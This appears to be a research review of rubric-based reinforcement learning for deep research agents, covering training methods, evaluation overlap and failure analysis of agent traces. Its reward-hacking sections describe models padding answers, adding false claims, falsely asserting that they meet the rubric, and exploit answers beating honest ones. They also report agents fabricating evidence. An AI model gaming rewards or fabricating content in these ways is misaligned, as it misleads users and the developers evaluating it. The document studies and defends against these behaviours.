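To compare sources of criteria, Shao and colleagues trained an early version of DR Tulu for 500 steps with different fixed rubrics. One was a general rubric for all questions, which covered qualities such as thoroughness and coherence. A language model given only the question wrote the "closed-book" rubrics, and a model also given search results wrote the search-based rubrics.

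| Rubric | ScholarQA-CS2 | Average of the other three benchmarks | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 73.4 | 48.5 | 54.7 |
| General | 80.6 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 46.3 | 55.6 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 48.0 | 56.7 |

Search-based rubrics did best overall, but the whole gain came from ScholarQA-CS2. On the other benchmarks, they mainly avoided the decline that the other rubrics caused. Citation quality makes up half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score, and the agents earned a separate reward for citations during training, so much of the gain may have come from that reward rather than the rubrics. These runs were short and used only scientific questions, which could also explain why other scores didn't improve.

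In longer runs, evolving rubrics did better than fixed search-based ones by up to 2 points, and the gap grew with training. Both did better than random rewards, which was a useful check because earlier work found that Qwen models can sometimes improve even with random rewards.

Shao and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of the citation reward. They split one run at step 650 and trained one branch with that reward and the other without it. At step 1,300, the branch without it had a slightly higher average, 61.2 compared with 60.6. They conclude that the rubrics drive the gains. But both branches had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the test doesn't measure the reward's early contribution. In the main run, they turned the reward off at step 650 and restored it at step 3,350 because citation quality had dropped.

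The method doesn't need a strong judge. In the main run, GPT-4.1 wrote the evolving criteria and GPT-4.1-mini graded the attempts. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, did both jobs, the average rose from 54.5 to 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 for the GPT models. (Shao and colleagues print the starting average as 53.9, but this doesn't match their four scores.) However, about 84% of the improvement with Qwen3-8B came from ScholarQA-CS2, and the score on DeepResearch Bench rose by only 0.1.

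The main run lasted 4,000 steps and took 70 days. By the end, scores had risen on every benchmark, by 16.0 points on ScholarQA-CS2, 14.7 on HealthBench, 7.2 on ResearchQA and 6.4 on DeepResearch Bench. Longer training on more varied questions seems to have produced improvements that the short experiments didn't.

### Training reward and test scores

A higher reward in training didn't always mean better reports. When Shao and colleagues skipped the worked examples and started reinforcement learning from Qwen3-8B, the model earned more reward than the version trained on the examples first, but scored much lower on the benchmarks. Within a single run, reward and test scores usually rose together. A developer can therefore use the reward to track one run, but not to choose between runs with different starting points.

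Shao and colleagues suggest several causes. The policy may learn to produce what GPT-4.1-mini in particular scores highly, while the benchmarks use other rubrics and mostly other judges. A weak starting model may also produce eight poor reports for a question, so that the judge ranks them on superficial features and GRPO reinforces whatever the top-ranked one did. The policy may also be exploiting the reward. They didn't investigate how much each cause contributed.

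### Writing the criteria before the question

A model that writes a rubric for an existing question has to guess what a good answer needs. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by finding the evidence first. It has a language model divide a topic into narrower questions, looking up documents for each in a stored copy of Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers. The resulting tree has about 54 questions on average. The model picks about five of the narrowest questions and combines them into a research request and a rubric of about seven criteria. Each factual criterion comes with the passages that support it, while other criteria require comparisons or conclusions. GPT-5.1 then checked each request and its rubric, and revised or rejected nearly all of them.

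The reward combines four scores between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searches

The last term reaches its maximum at six tool calls. Because the formula adds the scores, good citations can make up for weaker content. For example, take two reports with full marks for format and searches:

| Report | Rubric | Citations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.78 |
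| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.77 |

Report B does better on the rubric, but training favors report A.

Zhu and colleagues trained an agent from Qwen3-8B in 140 steps. It averaged 68.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench, about the same as DR Tulu's 68.2 at step 1,900. They estimate that their reinforcement learning used about 13 times fewer GPU-hours than DR Tulu's. Part of this saving comes from searching stored documents, since limits on live web searches had slowed DR Tulu's training. The number of attempts, a fairer comparison, was 6.8 times smaller. The finished DR Tulu still did better, averaging 69.8 on the same benchmarks.

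In a shorter experiment, Zhu and colleagues changed only the source of the rubrics. Agents averaged 67.1 with rubrics from the trees, 64.8 with closed-book rubrics and 63.3 with search-based ones. This favors the trees, although the questions came from the same trees and so suited their rubrics. Closed-book rubrics did better than search-based ones, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues found. The difference was only 1.5 points here and 1.1 in their study, so it isn't clear whether a quick search before writing a rubric helps.

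Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics without training an agent. They changed three to five facts, such as names and dates, in each of 750 reports. A judge using criteria from the trees scored the original above the altered copy 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for search-based criteria. This is good evidence that specific criteria help a judge notice wrong facts. The test didn't include omissions, which the judges in Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes were much worse at detecting.

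### Learning criteria from expert preferences

Lv and colleagues train a language model to write rubrics whose scores match people's preferences. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports, and three experts chose the better report in each pair by majority vote. The model proposes weighted criteria for the question, and an LLM judge uses them to score both reports. The model's reward is +1 if the report the experts chose scores higher and −1 otherwise. It also loses a point if the rubric's format is invalid, and gets extra reward when another judge considers the rubric good. Experts only have to choose between reports, which is much less work than writing criteria for every question.

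On new pairs, rubrics from the best rubric writer matched the experts' choice 65.7% of the time. Rubrics from GPT-5 without this training matched it 60.8% of the time, and a general rubric written by people matched it 48.8%, no better than chance. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed, as a practical upper limit. The real limit is probably higher, because the majority choice of three experts is less noisy than one expert's choice and so easier to match.

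They then used the rubrics to train Tongyi DeepResearch in a program that keeps separate notes, a plan and a draft:

| Rubrics used in training | DeepResearch Bench score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 41.8 |
| General, written by people | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 | 43.4 |
| Trained on expert preferences | 49.3 |

The last gain is surprisingly large for rubrics that predicted expert preferences only 5 points better than GPT-5's rubrics did. Small differences in accuracy may add up over many training steps. The rubric writer may also have learned to reward qualities that the benchmark's judge happens to score highly.

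### Mixing checkable and open-ended tasks

QUEST's training covers both checkable and open-ended tasks. Not all the checkable tasks have a single answer. Each checkable task has a tree of constraints, such as that an item has a certain property and that a cited page confirms it. A program gives partial credit with a language model's help. For open-ended tasks, the final score is the report's own score divided by the sum of its score and a reference report's, as in RACE.

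Xie and colleagues first tried two simpler methods for open-ended tasks. When the judge scored reports one at a time as 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, about half of the totals were close to the maximum. When it decided only whether the report beat the reference, nearly every report lost. In both cases, the attempts got such similar rewards that the policy had little to learn from. The final version uses five reward levels, giving 1 for a share of at least 0.5, 0 for a share below 0.425, and 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for shares in between. Small differences within a level no longer affect training, though a tiny difference at a boundary changes the reward by 0.25.

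QUEST's full reward also checks whether the cited pages support the claims:

reward = 0.75 × task score + 0.25 × task score × share of checked citations that support their claims

Multiplying by the task score means that an agent that fails the task earns nothing, even with perfect citations. It can also change which of two close agents earns more. On a checkable task, an agent with a task score of 0.6 and 90% of its citations supported would earn 0.585, while one with a task score of 0.7 and 60% supported would earn 0.63. In the same situation, DeepRubric's formula gave the higher reward to the report with better citations.

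### Tests that resemble the reward

Improvements are less convincing when the test works like the training reward. QUEST is the clearest case, because its reward for reports uses the same four qualities and the same formula as DeepResearch Bench, and Xie and colleagues then use that benchmark to show that the reports improved. Lv and colleagues also rely on DeepResearch Bench. They trained with a different judge, but a language model applies weighted criteria in both the reward and the test. Their result therefore doesn't establish that experts would prefer the new reports, even though the rubrics came from expert preferences.

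For DR Tulu, the overlap between training and evaluation varies by benchmark. GPT-4.1-mini graded both the training attempts and the ResearchQA test. On ScholarQA-CS2, better citations account for about 11 of the 16 points gained, and training rewarded citations in nearly the same way as the benchmark does. DR Tulu also gained 14.7 points on HealthBench, which is stronger evidence of improvement because its criteria come from medical experts and it has no separate citation score. However, the HealthBench judge was GPT-4.1, which also wrote the evolving criteria used in training, so this test isn't fully independent either.

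DeepRubric's agent also trained with a citation reward and improved on ScholarQA-CS2. But its largest gain from reinforcement learning, from 64.8 to 75.2, was on ResearchQA, which doesn't score citations separately.

Xie and colleagues also had four human annotators rank reports from four agents on the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, with 1 as the best rank. The annotators did not know which agent had written each report.

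| Agent | Average rank |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.83 |
| Google's agent, with Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2.09 |
| QUEST | 2.29 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.79 |

Human annotators clearly preferred QUEST's reports to Tongyi's, so QUEST's advantage isn't just an effect of the automated judge. But the ranking can't show how much the reward contributed, because QUEST also started from a newer model and learned from example reports that GPT-5.2 had polished. The annotators also didn't rank a version of QUEST from before reinforcement learning.

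## How trained models exploit rubric rewards

DR Tulu's training reward didn't always match its benchmark scores. One possible cause is reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without improving what the score is meant to measure. With a rubric, the policy may write text that the verifier wrongly credits, or it may meet the criteria while getting worse in ways they don't cover. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately.

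### One verifier for training, three judges for checking

The team at the data company Scale AI trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer questions in medicine and science. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written criteria. One verifier supplied the training reward. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. Any difference between the two scores therefore comes from the graders.

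In each field, the team trained one model with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on about 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the team compared the verifier's verdicts on 300 test questions with its verdicts at the previous check. A criterion is newly credited if the verifier now marks it as met and didn't the time before. The measure is:

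exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the verifier newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and all three judges reject 13 of them, the rate is 65%. A criterion that only two judges reject doesn't count.

| Field | Verifier | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
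| Medicine | Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak verifier in medicine, the rate also rose by about 25 points for larger models (14 billion and 32 billion parameters).

The rate is the share of new credits that the verifier gave by mistake. It can rise as a model runs out of real improvements, even if the model isn't getting better at fooling the verifier. The panel's scores are clearer evidence of harm. In medicine with the weak verifier, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training score kept rising.

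HealthBench scores followed the same pattern, peaking at 0.293 and ending at 0.277. The model lost about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%, which doesn't match their scores) but still finished well above the untrained model's 0.214. A weak verifier can therefore produce a better model by this measure, especially if training stops before scores decline. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* also cites earlier work in which models improved a lot with rewards from weaker supervisors.

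The 15% to 21% for the strong verifier is harder to interpret because the verifier was about as accurate as the judges checking it. In a separate comparison with medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 of 0.802, and the panel's members had between 0.797 and 0.809. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore have been correct.

### Three verifier errors

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 incorrect credits into three kinds of error. The examples in this table are invented.

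| Error | Share | Criterion | Text that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Gives the number of patients in the trial and how long it lasted | "The trial enrolled 90 patients." |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Warns that a correlation doesn't show that infection causes acne | "Several studies found more infection among people with acne, and treatment trials are under way." |
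| Accepting a related point instead of the required one | 29.4% | Says that needless antibiotics encourage resistance | "Antibiotics can upset the stomach." |

The instructions already required the verifier to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it, so clearer instructions may not help much. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

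*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder exploit. During training, a model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. To measure the effect, the researchers regraded such responses with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The quoting requirement makes it harder to credit missing content, but a judge could still quote the sentence about upset stomachs as support for the criterion about resistance.

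### A stopping signal from the model itself

Checking each criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable those answers are for the same model with and without the rubric:

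self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

A token is a word or part of a word, and a log-probability closer to zero means the model is more likely to write it. Suppose the average log-probabilities are −1.5 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, a gap of −0.6. If training raises the first average to −1.2, the gap shrinks to −0.3, because the model has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write if it could see it.

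In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. With the weak verifiers, this happened partway through training, while the training score gave no reason to stop. With the strong verifier, the gap kept improving almost to the end. A developer could use the gap to choose a stopping point with little compute. But because it measures how closely the model imitates its own attempts to follow the rubric, it can't detect faults the rubric doesn't cover.

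### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared answers from the untrained model with answers from the final medical model trained with the strong verifier. When the three panel judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

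| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

However, the judges without the rubric had instructions to score a response that lists many items with several errors lower than "a shorter response that is fully accurate". This standard is sensible, but it steers the judges toward the result the experiment found. With more neutral instructions, they might have preferred the untrained model less strongly.

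*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine with other models. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model to the rubric-trained one in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons. In science, the same judges preferred the untrained model in 1.2% and 90.3% of comparisons, and in writing both clearly preferred the trained model. The reversal therefore depends on the subject and, at least in science, on the judge.

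### How a padded report wins

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics caused the decline because they mostly rewarded additions. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

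Suppose the dermatologist's rubric has ten equally weighted presence criteria. A short report with no errors meets six of them and scores 0.6. A padded report meets eight and scores 0.8, but it also says that *H. pylori* causes most adult acne and that one course of antibiotics cures it permanently. Both claims are false, and no criterion covers them. If these were the only two attempts in a GRPO group, their advantages would be −1 and +1, and training would make both the padding and the false claims more likely.

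The developer could add a criterion that the report make no false statements, but it would need enough weight:

| Weight of the added criterion | Short report | Padded report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| 1 | 7 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.64 | 8 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.73 |
| 2 | 8 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.67 | 8 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.67 |
| 3 | 9 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.69 | 8 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.62 |

Even then, if the verifier misses the false claims, it passes both reports on the new criterion, and the padded one scores higher whatever weight that criterion has.

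The evidence that this happened in training is correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). This suggests that padding adds errors mainly by adding claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. But the model had still trained on the original rubrics. A direct test would train a model on rubrics that give absence criteria more weight, which they didn't do.

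The experiments cover small models giving single answers in medicine and science, with one training run for each setting. The reference judges are also language models, so they may make some of the same mistakes as the verifiers.

### Criteria that make up for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. With a weighted sum, a model that misses the most important decision can make up the lost points by adding easier material. The researchers first tested this by editing the untrained model's medical answers. Naming a concrete rubric item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

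They then trained Qwen3-4B with different ways of combining the criteria. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
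| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if the answer meets all of them | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall judgment | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that summing the criteria contributes to the problem. But even the best method still scored far below the untrained model.

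The result doesn't rule out incomplete rubrics as an explanation. ProRubric, the last method in the table, adds a clause to each group that cancels the group's credit if there is a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care. These clauses work much like absence criteria, and removing them lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. Both causes probably matter, since missing criteria let a model add faults without penalty and summing the points lets it raise its score through the additions.

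ProRubric may suit research reports less well than medical advice. On ResearchQA, where broad coverage is one of the goals, it scored slightly lower than the ordinary sum. The smaller model scored 61.1 with ProRubric and 62.9 with the sum, and a larger one scored 64.9 and 65.8.

### Dropping criteria at random

A model can exploit a fixed rubric by learning one template that always satisfies its generic criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All attempts at a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

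They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade answers to new questions. In medicine, with the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the verifier's score kept rising. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for that model. The later average covers steps 400 to 600.

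| Criteria used in training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, later average | Science, peak | Science, later average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half at each step | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the later averages by 2.0 and 7.0 points but didn't stop the decline. It changed the peaks much less, and in both fields the peak with the full rubric was higher than the later average with dropout. A developer who can find the peak, perhaps with the self-internalization gap, would therefore gain more by stopping training there than by using dropout. Dropping about 60% of the medical criteria led to a lower later average than dropping none.

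Most of these results come from single runs. When Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated the 50% setting in medicine with a 4-billion-parameter model, the later averages were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Their main results use the 26.2. A two-point gain from one run could therefore be chance. The science result is more convincing because dropout helped at all three model sizes. But both judges used rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropout reduces faults the rubrics don't cover.

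Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Block dropout, a variant that removes similar criteria together, beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. But the largest gain came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs.

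### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, which looks for weaknesses in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital gives this response full marks.

One method has a language model write a bad response that meets every criterion in the rubric. If a separate judge confirms that the response has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses points and a reviewer finds that the revision preserves the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds but ends early after three in a row without an accepted revision.

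The resulting rubrics gave the better of two responses a higher score 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best rival method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. Models trained with the resulting rubrics also had the best score in 13 of 15 benchmark results. The gain didn't come from making the rubrics much longer; on one benchmark, for example, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

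This is good evidence that the rubrics improved, but only indirect evidence about reward hacking, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't track a verifier and a stronger judge through training, but point to better results on benchmarks that adjust for length and formatting, which models often inflate. The method also finds only the defects that its attacker generates. A new criterion can catch the claim that Paris is in Asia, but the policy can still make other false claims. DR Tulu's negative criteria, which a model writes in response to faults that appear during training, can at least adapt as the policy's faults change.

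### Detecting a planted bias

Methods for detecting reward hacking are hard to test when nobody knows when the hacking began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solve this by deliberately biasing the reward. They add 0.5 whenever an answer has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and track the score with and without this bonus.

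They tested four features on two datasets with Qwen3-4B, and hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Hacking began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, and it began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because training reinforced the two together.

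The team also built an agent that compares early and late answers in the training logs, without access to the bonus. It detected the hacking in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step on its own, missed three of the six. But all six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have several. A developer could use the agent to decide when to inspect a run, but it doesn't repair the reward.

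### From single answers to research agents

None of these experiments trained an agent that searches the web. Padding could be worse in research reports, because they are longer and an agent can always find more related facts to include. But a verifier can also check a report's citations. A citation score, like the one in Zhu and colleagues' reward, could penalize the claim that *H. pylori* causes most adult acne, but only if the cited page doesn't support it.

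Judges also make mistakes on real research reports. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), one report correctly gave a Chinese film's earnings as 154.46 yi yuan, about $2.1 billion. Two judges called the figure fabricated because they read yi, which means a hundred million, as a billion, yet they didn't object to the same figure in the other report they were comparing. If such errors were common in training, an agent could lose reward for accurate statements. In another case, three judges preferred a report for its recent citations and concrete results, although it missed all three points in the rubric's most heavily weighted part.

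*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to research, giving models a fixed set of documents and a question the documents can't answer. One question asks for a definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials, so an honest answer has to say that no probability can be derived. But one criterion in a model-written rubric gave full marks for answering 0.0%, treating the lack of trials as evidence that the drug has no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while the honest one scored 36.

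Across 150 such tasks, rubrics from eleven models gave a dishonest answer at least as high a score as the honest one in 8% to 26% of cases. These rates depend heavily on the checker used to check the answers. On a harder set of 45 tasks, Qin and colleagues changed the checker but kept one model's rubrics, the answers and their scores the same, and the measured rate rose from 33.3% to 75.6%. The attacker was also a strong model with access to the rubric and instructions to exploit it. A policy in training receives only its rewards and might not find the same weaknesses.

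The gains that Lv and colleagues and others report for research agents are also uncertain, because judges measured most of them using weighted criteria. Without the criteria, the same judges might prefer the untrained agent, as happened in medicine. To find out, developers would need experts who haven't seen the rubric to compare reports from before and after rubric training.

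## How failures differ in recorded runs and finished reports

A report may leave out the most important *H. pylori* study because the agent never searched for it, opened it but ignored it, or later dropped it from its notes. The finished text looks the same in all three cases, but a developer would fix each one differently. Researchers therefore also study traces of the agent's runs, usually by having a language model label the errors in them.

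### Runs that end in a short answer

Yu and colleagues labeled runs on both kinds of task. For the fixed-answer tasks, they gave the same search and page-reading tools to GPT-5-mini and to MiroThinker-30B, an open model trained for research. GPT-5 then judged each trace. The table covers 100 questions from BrowseComp and 100 from XBench-DS, a Chinese set of multi-step search questions.

| Judge's label | BrowseComp, GPT-5-mini | BrowseComp, MiroThinker | XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini | XBench-DS, MiroThinker |
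|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 14 | 17 | 19 | 72 |
| Searched with poor queries | 41 | 47 | 3 | 4 |
| Relied on search snippets | 20 | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Stopped too early | 20 | 4 | 75 | 1 |
| Overlooked evidence it had found | 2 | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| Followed a fruitless trail | 3 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| *Correct answers* | 15 | 17 | 41 | 73 |

GPT-5-mini often stopped before it had found the evidence it needed. MiroThinker kept searching but more often overlooked evidence that it had already retrieved. On BrowseComp, where indirect clues hide the subject of the question, poor search queries were the most common problem for both.

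Yu and colleagues tested each model on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the share of error-free runs was within five percentage points of the share of correct answers, which they interpret as confirming that their categories are valid. But the judge's labels weren't independent of the outcome, because the judge received the correct answer along with each trace and was instructed to define success as retrieving everything needed to match that answer. A run that ended in a wrong answer could therefore hardly count as error-free, so the two shares would be close even if the judge was bad at telling one type of error from another.

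The exception is GPT-5-mini on XBench-DS, which had 19 error-free runs but 41 correct answers. It answered 59 questions incorrectly, so at least 16 of the 75 runs that "stopped too early" still gave the right answer. The model may have guessed or remembered these answers. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) marks errors in individual passages of a trace and also finds them in 36.9% of successful runs. Gaps in the evidence were the most common error there, but runs with rarer errors, such as a missed check, were more likely to fail.

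Poor queries are also so common that the label alone explains little about why a run failed. In *QREF* (2026), 86.3% of complete runs by the search agent WebSailor contained at least one ineffective batch of queries, so a judge who knows that an answer is wrong can easily find a bad query to blame.

Technical errors seem to matter less. On GAIA, about 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained one, such as entering a web address into the search engine instead of opening the page, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, only 25% of its steps contained a technical error, and it answered 17% correctly. Agents can evidently recover from many of these errors, but the comparison doesn't show that they are harmless, because BrowseComp is much harder.

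### Missing evidence and mishandled evidence

Studies of search agents disagree about whether failed runs mostly lack the evidence or mishandle it. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to poor exploration. *SearchAuditor* (2026) finds that only 22.8% of failed runs never retrieved the decisive evidence.

The definitions explain some of the difference. *Explore Before Committing* labels a run by the earliest stage at which its error became unrecoverable. If an agent commits to the wrong scientist at the start and later ignores a page about the right one, the run can count as an exploration failure even though the agent retrieved the evidence. The two studies also tested different agents.

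How agents fail also varies with how much they search. Across the eight agents in *SearchAuditor*, the median number of tool calls in failed runs ranged from 5 to 75. Agents that searched little missed the evidence in 29% to 33% of their failures, compared with 16% to 19% for agents that searched a lot. More than half of the heavy searchers' failures came from mixing up candidate answers or forgetting one of the question's conditions. In an example from *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, an agent settled on a candidate too soon and named a song from the soundtrack of the wrong television drama.

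Longer searches don't reliably fix the failures caused by stopping early. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) compared six agents and found only a weak relationship between search effort and answer quality. Useful evidence often appeared early, but the agents kept searching.

### The same judge on reports

For report tasks, Yu and colleagues ran two agents on the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. Open Deep Research used GPT-5, and Step Deep Research used the model Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-5 again judged the traces, this time for three kinds of error, and a run could have more than one.

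| | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no error | 44 | 13 |
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Made claims its sources didn't support | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored a conflict or leaned too much on some sources | 10 | 23 |
| *RACE score* | 0.536 | 0.480 |

One report assessed whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can measurably benefit its region. The agent had seen a figure of $295 million for direct spending at one airport but reported $153 million, without mentioning the conflict. It also gave precise job numbers from studies it had been unable to open. The judge found no drift, because the report answered the question. A reader who checked only whether the report was on topic and well organized would have missed both problems.

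Open Deep Research had more error-free runs than Step Deep Research and a higher RACE score, but the RACE scores reflect little of the difference in errors. Open Deep Research's RACE score of 0.536 means its reports scored about 16% higher than the reference reports, although the judge found an error in 56 of its 100 runs. Step Deep Research's reports scored about 92% as high as the reference reports, and the judge found errors in 87 of its runs.

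These results don't show what caused each agent's errors, because the agents differ in both model and framework. GPT-5 was the only judge and also the model behind one of the two agents, so it may have missed faults that it tends to produce itself. Yu and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with GPT-5's labels.

Yu and colleagues also weakened the comparison between short answers and reports by giving the judge a different list of errors for each kind of task. The judge couldn't label a report run as "stopped too early" or a short-answer run as "drifted from the request", so the lists produced part of the apparent difference in failures. A fairer comparison would use one list for both, with a judge that doesn't see the correct answers.

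### Fourteen types of failure

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, from the AI agent team at the phone maker OPPO, has a longer list. The team first had seven experts rewrite the tasks in DeepResearch Bench with more explicit requirements, and added 419 checklist items. It calls the result FINDER. It then derived 14 types of failure from about 1,000 reports by agents, using a method from social science called grounded theory, in which categories come from the material instead of a list fixed in advance:

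1. Five language models from different companies analyzed the runs and named the failures they saw. The team gave them some example categories from earlier research to start with.
2. A program found similar names, a language model merged them where appropriate, and the team discarded rare ones. This left 51 concepts.
3. Over three rounds, the team grouped the concepts into broader types. In each round, three experts independently labeled a sample of 24 or 54 runs, then spent about five hours resolving their disagreements and refining the definitions.
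4. The team sorted the resulting 14 types into three groups, for reasoning, retrieval and generation.

It then labeled 36 runs from two agents that it hadn't used to build the list, and found no new types of failure. This is some evidence that the list is complete, but the example categories and the models' shared habits could have made the list miss a type of failure from the start.

The most common type is "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent adds professional-sounding terms, methods or references without factual support. It makes up 18.95% of all the failures. The next most common types are gathering too little outside information (16.30%), shallow analysis (11.09%), content that doesn't meet the specifications (10.73%) and misunderstanding the request (10.55%). Failing to verify important or conflicting information accounts for another 8.72%.

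Fabrication tended to occur along with weak retrieval. The team takes this to mean that agents invent evidence when they lack it. That explanation is plausible and fits the airport report, but the analysis shows only a correlation.

The team reports each agent's failures as a score. With 100 tasks and *E* failures, the formula is:

score = 100 × cos(90° × *E* ÷ 100)

Solving for *E* recovers the number of failures behind the published scores:

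| Agent | RACE score | Reasoning failures | Retrieval failures | Generation failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 50.95 | 29 | 15 | 29 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.28 | 23 | 38 | 87 |
| o3 Deep Research | 46.25 | 47 | 74 | 71 |

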